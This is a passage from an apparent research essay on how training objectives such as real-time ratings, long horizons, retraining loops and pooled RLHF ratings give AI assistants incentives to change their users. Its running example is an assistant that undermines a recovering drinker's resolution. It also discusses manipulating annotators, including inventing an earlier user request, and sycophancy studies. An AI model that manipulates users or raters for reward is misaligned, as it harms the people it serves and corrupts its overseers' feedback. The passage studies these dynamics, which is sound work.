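A silent assistant also differs from no assistant at all. Krakovna and colleagues note that some researchers define inaction as the system never being switched on, and others as the system running but taking no action. The two definitions may be equivalent for a robot in an empty room, but they can differ when there is a user. A user who asks an installed assistant for alcohol and gets no answer might take the silence as a refusal, or might drive to the shop. A user who never had an assistant would have no silence to interpret, and might have asked a friend instead.

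Sometimes doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a program driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a penalty based on inaction would not penalise the program for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. When a user describes a crisis, the obvious default is for the assistant to point them to help, but choosing that default already involves a judgement about how an assistant ought to behave.

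Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define. In one of their examples, a recommender has to show the user something, so they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. They defend the concept as a theoretical tool, and add that developers should be more cautious about influence when nobody can say what inaction would be. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves those developers without a measurement.

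### Baselines in research on social media

Researchers who study social media have had to choose baselines in practice, because measuring how far a platform's algorithm amplifies some posts over others also requires a comparison with something neutral. Carroll and colleagues list four baselines from this literature. Perhaps the most common is a feed that shows the newest posts first. The others are a different recommendation algorithm, no platform at all, and randomly chosen posts.

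Each baseline isolates a different effect. A newest-first feed shows what the ranking adds, but it still includes only accounts the person follows, which earlier recommendations may have suggested. A company can compare its algorithm with a different one to learn which changes users more, even if both change them a great deal. Taking people off the platform measures the effect of the whole service, including the friends they met there and the time it took up. A feed of random posts removes the personal selection, but hardly anyone would choose to read it, so it is an unrealistic way to represent a person left alone.

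The random baseline comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Ideally, they wanted to know how a person's preferences would develop if the person were "omniscient" and had full control over the process. Since nobody can observe this, they used a random recommender instead. This substitute is far from the ideal, because an omniscient drinker with full control over their own preferences might never relapse, whereas a drinker whom the assistant leaves alone often does. Carroll and colleagues also measure change from the user's initial preferences, but they warn against minimising that change blindly, since this would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are.

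An experiment on the platform X shows how much the choice between a "never on" and an "off from now on" baseline can matter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 users who finished, some had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

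Switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with.

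Gauthier and colleagues explain part of the asymmetry by the fact that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. An earlier study replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The result from X suggests that such a finding doesn't rule out an earlier effect of the algorithm. However, the evidence for the asymmetry is weakened by the fact that people had chosen their original feed themselves. Only about a quarter had opted out of the algorithmic default, and they may have differed from the rest in how easily they could be swayed.

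The drinking example has no such lasting effect. If an assistant that has always indulged stops responding in week 6, the user starts to recover at the natural rate. The gap between this user and one who never had an assistant falls from 0.445 to about 0.04 after seven weeks. To represent what happened on X, the model's external state would need to include the accounts a person follows, which would continue to affect θ after the algorithm stopped. An assistant could leave similar traces, such as a standing weekly order for wine.

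### How alcohol use disorder develops over time

The natural distribution in the drinking example is invented, but research on alcohol use disorder suggests what a real one might look like. In *Investigating Factors Associated With Spontaneous Remission in Individuals With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Zaiser, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 747 people at three German sites who met the diagnostic criteria and had never had treatment. They reassessed 462 of them a year later. Of these, 58% still had the disorder, 23% were in early remission (they no longer met any criterion, except possibly craving), and 19% met one criterion, which is too few for a diagnosis.

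Those who still had the disorder had begun the year with more symptoms and heavier drinking, so a single natural distribution would describe neither group well. The figures probably also make the natural course look better than it is, because the study excluded people with recent withdrawal symptoms and anyone who started treatment during the year, and 285 participants did not complete the final assessment.

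A year is too short to show whether recovery lasts. Other researchers followed 461 people for 16 years after they first sought help for a drinking problem. In the first year, 362 entered treatment or joined Alcoholics Anonymous, and 99 did neither. People counted as in remission if they had spent six months either abstinent or drinking moderately, without drinking problems.

| | Help in the first year | No help in the first year |
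|---|---|---|
| People | 362 | 99 |
| In remission after 3 years | 226 (62%) | 43 (43%) |
| Of these, relapsed by year 16 | 97 (43%) | 26 (60%) |

Only 17 of the 99 people without early help were in remission at three years and had not relapsed at the later follow-ups. The researchers checked only the six months before each follow-up, so they could have missed relapses in between. People also chose whether to get help, so the difference between the groups is not purely an effect of treatment.

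Other studies give a more hopeful picture. A Dutch study summarised in Boston University's *Remission and Relapse in the General Population* found that 69–74% of people with alcohol dependence were in full or partial remission after three years, and that few relapsed. The German review *Long-term courses of alcohol dependence* puts recovery at 66–78% among dependent people who use neither addiction treatment nor self-help groups. Much of the difference probably comes from sampling, since general-population surveys include many people whose problems never became bad enough for them to seek help. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* adds that researchers define remission in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

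A developer's choice of comparison sample can decide whether an assistant appears to have done harm. Suppose half the users of an assistant have recovered after three years. The assistant seems to have held them back if they are compared with the people in the Dutch survey, but it seems to have helped slightly if they are compared with the 99 people who sought help and did not get it in the first year.

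None of these studies measured cognitive states. A person can meet the criteria for alcohol use disorder while firmly resolved to stop, and can switch between wanting to stop and wanting to drink many times within a six-month follow-up period. The studies do show that people with drinking problems change a great deal without an assistant, and that they would not have chosen many of those changes. An assistant that matched this course perfectly would reproduce the relapses as well as the recoveries.

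The natural course also includes whatever help the person would have found without the assistant. Some users would have joined Alcoholics Anonymous or told a friend about their drinking. If they confide in the assistant instead, it has influenced them by replacing that help, even if it never encourages them to drink.

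## Influence incentives: when the highest-scoring behaviour changes the user

An assistant can influence a user even when nothing in its training favours the change, as when someone confides in it instead of in a friend. The problem is more serious when the training objective gives its highest score for changing the user, because better training then makes the change more likely.

### From influence to incentive

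A training objective gives a score, U(ξ), to every complete history ξ, which is the whole record of situations, cognitive states and actions up to the horizon. Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive by looking at the policies with the highest expected score. The incentive exists if every such policy, π*, influences the user:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

The definition requires every highest-scoring policy to change the user because, if one did not, a developer could choose it without lowering the score.

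Whether the incentive exists depends on whose ratings the objective counts. The real-time objective scores each step by the user's state at that moment:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Scoring each step by the user's state at that step is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It also resembles how companies already use the data they collect. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time is scored on each click by the user's state when they clicked, and an assistant trained on the sum of thumbs-up ratings given during a conversation would be scored in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues call the match approximate because it depends on several assumptions, including that the recorded history is rich enough to reveal the user's state. Other objectives score every step by the user's initial or final state.

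### Persuasion as an investment

In the drinking example, suppose the user starts out resolved. If the assistant declines every week, the user stays resolved and the assistant scores +2 each week, for a total of 2H over H weeks. If it indulges every week, it scores −5 on the first order, when the user is still resolved, and +4 on each later order, when the user is drinking. The total is −5 + 4(H − 1), or 4H − 9.

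| Horizon in weeks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Always indulge | −5 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 31 |

Indulging has the higher total score from the fifth week onward. The first order scores −5, whereas a refusal would have scored +2, so indulging starts 7 points behind. It then gains 2 points on refusing in each later week, which puts it 1 point ahead after four more weeks.

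For any horizon of five weeks or more, the only best policy is to indulge every week. Declining for a while before indulging only delays the extra points. Waiting for the user to relapse unaided avoids the −5 but uses up weeks. With five weeks to go, doing nothing for one week and then acting as well as possible earns 9.6 on average, less than indulging every week. Under this policy of indulging every week, the user is certain to be drinking in week 2, compared with a 20% chance without the assistant, so the real-time objective creates an influence incentive.

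At horizons of two to four weeks, the objective also creates an influence incentive, but the best policy is to decline every week, which keeps the user resolved more reliably than leaving them alone. Extending the horizon from four weeks to five turns this incentive to support the user into an incentive to undermine them, and the definition covers both.

A harsher first rating would change the plan but not remove the incentive. If the resolved user rated the first order at −10, indulging from the start would win only once the horizon reached eight weeks. At −50 it would never win, because waiting for an unaided relapse would always score better. With seven weeks or more to go, the best policy would then be to stop supporting the resolution, do nothing until the user relapsed, and indulge them every week after that so that they never recovered. It would return to declining orders only if the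 user was still resolved near the end. The incentive to undermine the user would disappear if a drinking user were no easier to please than a resolved one. If the drinking user rated orders at only +2, there would be no extra points to make up for those lost by undermining the resolution.

The same arithmetic applies to Bob and the conspiracy theories. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0, because the −100 for the first theory cancels the +100 for the second. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. For the same reason, the real-time objective favours nudging Diana to exercise.

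Real-time reward can favour influencing a person who never stops preferring to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues use such a case to answer a defender of real-time reward, who could say that if the ratings are right, the converted Bob really is much more satisfied, and perhaps the recommender should convert him. In their example, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate the same two options at 25 and 20, so they still prefer to be left alone. But each act of influence lowers the current rating by 5 points and raises the next by 20, so the best policy by real-time reward is to influence them at every step except the last. Over ten steps this earns 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone.

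The defender can still argue that a life rated at 20 is better than one rated at 5. This again assumes that ratings in the two states share a scale, and it also assumes that a person's wellbeing is the sum of how they rate each moment. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Even someone who accepts them should hesitate to let an assistant act against a wish the user holds both before and after the change.

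### A general theorem

Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for a class of cases. In these cases, the user has only two possible cognitive states, θ_b before the influence and θ_a after it. The user starts in θ_b, and nothing happens by chance. The user moves to θ_a only if the assistant takes a particular action in a particular situation, which it can reach. Once in θ_a, the user stays there.

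The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step when the assistant follows policy π for ever, starting from situation s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · U_RT(first h steps), as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_a) − max r̄(π_b, s₀, θ_b) > ε

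where the maximum is over all policies π_b that never take the influencing action. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive. In words, if the assistant can earn a higher average rating from the changed user than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon makes changing the user the best policy. The margin can be tiny and the initial cost can be huge.

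The proof builds a policy that beats every policy without influence. This policy takes the quickest route to the situation where influence is possible, influences the user, and then follows π. This route takes a fixed number of steps, so their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The new policy's long-run average is therefore the same as π's, which is more than ε above that of any policy without influence. Over a long enough horizon h, its total is ahead by more than εh. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many policies without influence, so one horizon is long enough to beat them all.

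Neither Bob nor the drinker strictly fits the theorem. Bob returns to his old views when the recommender leaves him alone, and the drinker relapses and recovers by chance. The direct calculations for both still hold, but the condition that the user never goes back matters more when the assistant has less power. The following variation on the drinking example, which is not from Carroll and colleagues, keeps the ratings and gives the assistant a weaker effect:

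| Action | Weekly chance that a resolved user relapses | Weekly chance that a drinking user recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Indulge | 0.4 | 0.05 |

In the long run, always declining scores −0.33 points a week and always indulging scores 3. The best policy scores 3.33 by declining when the user is resolved and indulging when they are drinking. Placing an order for a resolved user still loses 7 points, but now it often fails to change them, and any change eventually wears off, so later gains no longer make up for the loss.

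Even this milder assistant influences the user. Its refusals double the average length of a resolution, from five weeks to ten, and its orders double the average spell of drinking, from ten weeks to twenty. The user is still resolved a third of the time, as they would be without the assistant. So a long horizon may lead to an assistant that supports whatever the user currently wants and makes each phase harder to leave, rather than one that attacks the user's resolutions.

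### What a longer horizon changes

Some researchers recommend short horizons to avoid influence, while others give examples of influence that increases reward within a single step, or that a longer horizon removes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating several effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes three weeks of reassurance to weaken a user's resolution, an assistant trained on two-week episodes cannot learn that reassurance works, because each episode ends before the resolution fails. A longer horizon also gives influence time to raise the assistant's score, as it does from the fifth week in the drinking example.

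But a longer horizon can also capture harmful effects that a short one misses. Suppose a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better rating immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and their later ratings fall. A recommender that maximises only the next rating shows clickbait, while one that maximises ratings over several steps shows news, at least until the final step, when there are no later ratings left to lower. If it replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches a final step, so it never shows clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

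These effects can follow one another for the same kind of influence. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them earns −10 in each of the first two steps and 9 in the third, then one point less in each later step. Influence has the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the lower total for all others. In an even more artificial example, influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one.

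A developer therefore cannot apply one safe horizon to everything. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait might give the recommender enough time to learn how to make people dependent on it. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say whether real recommenders find such strategies is still an open question.

### Why training on one step at a time is no guarantee

Clickbait shows that influence can be rewarded within one step. (The definition, read strictly, covers only the states in which the user gives ratings, so with a one-step horizon the state that follows must count as well.) The drinking example has a less obvious case. An assistant that maximises only this week's rating declines when the user is resolved (+2) and indulges when the user is drinking (+4). It never breaks a resolution, but it keeps every drinking user drinking, when one in ten would recover each week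 without it.

Language models trained on ratings of single replies may have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's wellbeing, claims that short-horizon preference signals reinforce replies that feel supportive in the moment, often by agreeing with the user, even when this leads to worse outcomes later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current reinforcement learning for language models for ignoring how people's preferences may deteriorate over long periods. A one-step objective counts only the immediate reaction, so it rewards flattery that pleases people now even if the flattery harms them later.

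Training that looks one-step may also have a long horizon in practice. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video separately, based on its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. A company using such a system deploys it, records what happens, retrains the predictor on the new records and deploys it again. Each retraining estimates the long-term results of the current policy, and each deployment switches to the choices with the best estimates. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the estimates are accurate enough, it ends at the best long-horizon policy, even though no version of the system plans ahead.

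To see how this happens in the drinking example, suppose developers train a model to predict the user's total rating over five weeks, including the current one. Each new version of the assistant picks the action with the highest prediction. The first version always declines, except in a few random trials of other actions. The figures below are accurate five-week predictions for each version. Doing nothing never has the highest prediction.

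| Version in use | Resolved user: decline | Resolved user: indulge | Drinking user: decline | Drinking user: indulge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always declines | 10 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Declines if resolved, indulges if drinking | 10 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| 3. Always indulges | 9 | 11 | 2 | 20 |

Under version 1, indulging a resolved user appears to score very badly, because the assistant would refuse the newly drinking user the following week and earn another −5. Indulging a drinking user looks slightly better than refusing, so version 2 indulges them. Under version 2, a resolved user who starts drinking will be indulged every week from then on, so breaking the resolution is worth 11 points, compared with 10 for leaving it intact. Version 3 therefore breaks the resolution, and further retraining changes nothing. Each update looks like a small improvement in the metric.

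Carroll and colleagues add that real systems may not follow this path exactly, because accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users change for other reasons, and recommenders also filter and reorder their choices for variety. Nobody has yet measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

The way developers select among systems can also lengthen the horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a program that had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best immediate guess was zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. An ordinary learning algorithm made the best immediate guesses. The researchers then trained several copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection could favour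 programs that made their own future task easier, and the researchers observed high rates of this behaviour even though the performance measure had not changed.

By the same logic, a company could train several assistants on single-reply ratings and keep the one whose users were happiest after three months. The choice between assistants would then have a horizon of three months, even though each was trained with a horizon of one reply. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

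### Side effects and control

An older concept, the instrumental control incentive, covers some of the same cases. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark a program's decision and its score. In the drinking example, one path runs from this week's reply to the user's state next week, and then to next week's rating.

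To test for an instrumental control incentive on something, X, one imagines that the decision could affect X separately from everything else it affects, and asks whether this would change the score. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every best policy,

E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U]

where U_X(d) is the score when X responds to some decision d while everything else stays as it is under the best policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. "Allows" is important here, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. A diagram without such a path rules the incentive out, but a diagram with one does not establish that the incentive exists, or how strong it is.

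An instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, while an influence incentive includes them. Suppose developers scored an assistant only on how unpredictable its actions were. The best policy would choose at random among declining, doing nothing and indulging. In the original drinking example, a resolved user would then stay resolved with probability 0.6 instead of the natural 0.8. Every best policy would change the user, so there is an influence incentive, but the user's state doesn't affect the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The reverse can also happen, as when a recommender with a long horizon shows news because clickbait would damage the user's trust. Trust affects the recommender's score, but its best policy leaves trust unchanged.

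The narrower concept is useful to developers who want to remove the incentive to manipulate and are willing to accept some accidental change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) explains that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its remaining, unmotivated behaviour is harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. An example can prove instability, but proving stability seems hard. Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition because people may not be stable in this sense. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also counts changes that are by-products of optimisation, and measures them against a baseline policy.

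### Incentive without intent

An influence incentive comes from how behaviour is scored, so it does not show that a system intends to change the user. Intent concerns why the system acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test of intent, which supposes that an outcome would happen whatever the system did. If the system could then do at least as well by acting differently, causing that outcome was its reason for acting as it did.

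The assistant that indulges for five weeks meets this test. If the user were certain to be drinking from week 2 whatever the assistant did, the assistant could decline in week 1, indulge afterwards and earn 2 + 16 = 18 points instead of 11. Its only reason to place the first order is therefore to change the user. The assistant that acts at random would fail the test, because nothing about the user affects its score.

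This reasoning assumes that the assistant chooses the highest-scoring policy. With a real system, researchers can only change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. In one test, a user told GPT-4 they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. This suggests that it gave the first reply to get the user help.

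The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. If an assistant stopped reassuring a drinker once they had given up their resolution, the result would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Even a clear result would show only that the assistant intended to change the user. Manipulation usually means something more, such as deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

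### From the best policy to a trained assistant

One objection is that training may not find the best policy. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a behaviour that earned high scores in training but was different from the one the researchers rewarded.

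Krueger and colleagues have useful terms for this gap. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way. The theorem concerns only whether an incentive is present. In the retraining example, the incentive would have been present but not pursued if the first version of the assistant had interacted only with resolved users and never tried placing an order. That version would never have changed, because it would have had no evidence that indulging could raise its score.

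Today's assistants may also be bad at recognising the user's current state, which the ideal policy can require. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on simulated months of conversation in which users' preferences changed. All of them chose the user's outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain, and adding memory systems did not solve the problem. This weakness could protect users from influence that depends on good timing, but not in the original drinking example, where the best policy over five weeks or more is to indulge every week, whatever the user's state.

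An assistant also does not need to understand what it is doing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that taking advantage of such opportunities may require advanced causal reasoning, but simpler routes may exist, since "competence often precedes comprehension". The retraining example is a simpler route because each version only picks the highest number in a table.

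Given this objection, the theorem cannot be used to predict whether a particular assistant manipulates its users, how soon it would start, or how many people it would affect. It still implies that if an assistant trains on real-time ratings over long periods, and changed users are easier to please, developers cannot rely on more effective training to remove the problem. More effective training brings the assistant closer to the highest-scoring policy, which is one that changes the user.

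Whether changed users are easier to please is an empirical question, and the resulting incentive can benefit the user. Suppose the drinking user rated an order at +1.5 instead of +4. Over a long horizon, a sober user would then yield more total reward than a drinking one. The best policy by real-time reward would never break a resolution. With 15 weeks or more to go, it would refuse even a user who was already drinking, because the better ratings that followed would outweigh one rating of −5.

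## Why an evaluator may rate a helpful but restrictive assistant poorly

The calculations so far assumed that the scores reflect a known state of the user. A real training dataset usually contains conversations and ratings, with no record of what the rater craved or knew about earlier conversations. This matters a great deal when an assistant restricts a user at the user's own request, because the people who rate a refusal often cannot see why it was helpful, or do not care at that moment.

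### One refusal, four evaluators

Suppose the user asks for a bottle of wine after a bad day. The assistant declines and offers support, as the user had asked it to some weeks earlier. A resolved user would rate this refusal +2, but the user is craving a drink that evening, so a developer who asks for a rating immediately gets −5.

The assistant's later behaviour affects which user gives a rating months afterwards, so the delayed rating is not an independent check on the assistant. If the assistant has kept declining, the user is resolved and gives +2. If it has done nothing since that evening, the user is resolved only about a third of the time, and the average rating is about −2.7. If it has indulged them, they are drinking and give −5.

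Delayed ratings can even favour the order over the refusal. A user who starts drinking because of an order later rates it +4, while a user who stays resolved later rates a refusal +2. Carroll and colleagues note the same problem in Bob's case, where converting him to conspiracy theories is best even over a single step if the ratings come from his final state.

The fourth evaluator is a paid annotator who sees only the last exchange, in which an adult asks for a legal product and the assistant refuses and offers support. The assistant is keeping a promise, but the annotator can't see the earlier request behind it, so the reply looks like an unwanted lecture. The running example has no number for this annotator, whose rating depends on their own views about alcohol and about what an assistant should do.

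Missing context can also make permissive answers look better than they are. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety scores judges gave the same advice with and without information about the user. On a seven-point scale, health advice for moderately vulnerable users scored about 5 without that information and about 4 with it. For financial advice to such users, the scores were roughly equal. The analysis was exploratory and concerned advice rather than refusals, but an annotator who imagines an average user could make the same mistake when rating an order of wine.

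### An incentive to influence the annotator

When an annotator supplies the ratings, the score depends on the annotator's cognitive state, not the user's. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives the assistant a direct incentive to influence the annotator. They picture an annotator who starts each comparison in the same state, changes a little with every word of the reply, and judges the whole reply from their final state. A reply can therefore win the comparison by being flattering or authoritative, or by hiding information.

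In the drinking example, the assistant could begin its refusal by reminding the user of their earlier request. Few people would object to this, and it would probably get a better rating because it gives the annotator the missing context. But an annotator who sees only the last exchange cannot check the reminder, so an assistant could get the same rating by inventing an earlier request.

Carroll and colleagues leave open how far an incentive to influence annotators becomes an incentive to influence users. If annotators like reassurance, training makes reassurance more common, and some users who receive it may drink more. Their drinking would be a side effect, since it would not affect the score, but it could harm them just as much as if it did.

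### Pooling ratings from different states

Developers normally combine ratings from many people and occasions. Let q be the share of ratings that come from users in the drinking state. If nothing in the recorded conversations distinguishes the two states, a reward model fitted to numerical ratings can do no better than predict the average for each action:

- decline: 2(1 − q) − 5q = 2 − 7q
- indulge: −5(1 − q) + 4q = 9q − 5
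- do nothing: 0

Declining has the highest average when q is below 2/7 (about 29%), and indulging does when q is above 5/9 (about 56%). Between these values, doing nothing has the highest average, although no user in either state ranks it first. An assistant trained on the average in this range would do nothing, so a user who had asked for help would relapse at the natural rate.

Carroll and colleagues observe that a fixed mixture of this kind is equivalent to the reward function of a cognitive state that perhaps nobody could be in. At q = 0.4, for instance, the averages are −0.8 for declining, −1.4 for indulging and 0 for doing nothing, which are not the ratings of either the resolved user or the drinking user.

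The value of q depends on when developers ask. Suppose they survey a group of users who all started out resolved and whose assistants have done nothing so far, and ask each of them to rate all three actions. The natural reward distribution then gives these results:

| Week of the survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users drinking (q) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
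| Average for declining | 2 | 0.60 | −0.38 | −1.07 | −1.55 | −1.88 | −2.12 |
| Average for indulging | −5 | −3.20 | −1.94 | −1.06 | −0.44 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Highest average | Decline | Decline | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Indulge |

A developer who ran the survey in week 2 would train an assistant that supports the resolution, and one who ran it in week 7 would train an assistant that undermines it.

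An even larger share of ratings from ordinary use would come from users in the drinking state, because only a user who asks for alcohol gets a refusal to rate. If users are resolved half the time but are ten times more likely to ask for alcohol when drinking than when resolved, 10 of every 11 rated requests come from drinking users. Declining then averages −4.4 and indulging +3.2. The ratings don't include the satisfaction of a resolved user who did not ask for wine and was glad to have none in the house.

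### Comparisons instead of numbers

RLHF usually relies on comparisons between answers, which give different thresholds. Carroll and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines different people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

If each pair of actions in the drinking example comes up equally often, and users in each state choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the rule ranks declining first when q is below 0.43 and indulging first when q is above 0.53. (These thresholds, like the survey figures, extend the example and are not from Carroll and colleagues.) The range in which doing nothing is best becomes much narrower, because comparisons mostly record which action a user prefers and lose much of the information about how strongly. A drinking user who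 rated a refusal at −50 instead of −5 would hardly change the result.

If the conversations reveal the user's state, the reward model can learn separate ratings for each state. This solves the pooling problem, but training on the rating each user gives at the time brings back the real-time objective and its influence incentive.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats a shift in the rater's state as a distinct kind of bias and proposes an audit to detect it. It contrasts this bias with sycophancy, which depends on whether the reply flatters the user or agrees with them. A change in the rater's state can alter the rating even when the content of the reply stays the same. In both cases the reward model can learn the bias, and training can then amplify it.

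*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when training makes an assistant endorse the user's view more often. To a first approximation, this happens when, among the replies the assistant would have given before training, those that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than the rest.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on how the trained assistant behaves. Training usually balances a high reward against staying close to the original assistant. With only two possible replies, the best compromise multiplies the original odds of giving the higher-rated reply by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward and β measures how much weight training gives to reward. Suppose the assistant originally indulges and declines equally often, and half the ratings come from each state. Indulging averages −0.5 and declining averages −1.5, so the gap is 1. If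 β is 3, the odds of indulging become about 20 to 1, and the assistant indulges 95% of the time even though the raters were evenly divided.

### How people rate answers that agree with them

Research on real ratings suggests that people often prefer the more agreeable answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also found, in existing comparison data, that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

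*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about conflicts with others. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from an internet forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

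Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. After the live chats, those who had talked to the endorsing chatbot also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Compared with the other group, they judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants gave their ratings after the conversation, when the chatbot had already affected how they saw the dispute. They might have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the agreement, or because the chatbot had convinced them that they were right and they then judged its advice to be accurate. The experiments do not separate these explanations. In DR-MDP terms, the ratings depended on the participants' cognitive state at the end of the conversation, so the chatbot could raise its ratings by influencing the participants.

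A lower rating does not mean that a reply had less influence. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI rated the reply lower, but the endorsements affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

### Ratings from ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied user ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in everyday use. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used an automated classifier to pick out those that could disempower the user. An interaction counted if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed over to Claude a moral judgement or a decision that depended on their own values.

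All three kinds of potential disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. When the conversation showed signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. But users who seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, gave far fewer. Some of them wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

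This difference is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognised such actions by the user's expressions of regret. But it also fits the idea that ratings fall only once a user notices the harm. A user whose beliefs have changed, such as a drinker who now believes a nightly drink is harmless, may never notice it.

Sharma and colleagues note that each rating applied to a whole conversation and that they could not know how the same user would have rated a different reply. The users also chose to leave ratings, so they may not be typical. Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds was severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

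The researchers also checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct for this preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This suggests that the reward model did not favour such replies, as users apparently did, but also did not favour alternatives such as refusing or asking users about their own values. The researchers add that the true effect may be smaller than measured, because the program that labelled the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

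### Ratings before and after the outcome

People may rate an answer differently once they know what it led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference in terms of prediction. When a user rates advice immediately, they are estimating how well things will turn out:

immediate rating: E[U(s)], where s follows the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight rating: E[U(s)], where s follows a forecast made independently of what the assistant told the user

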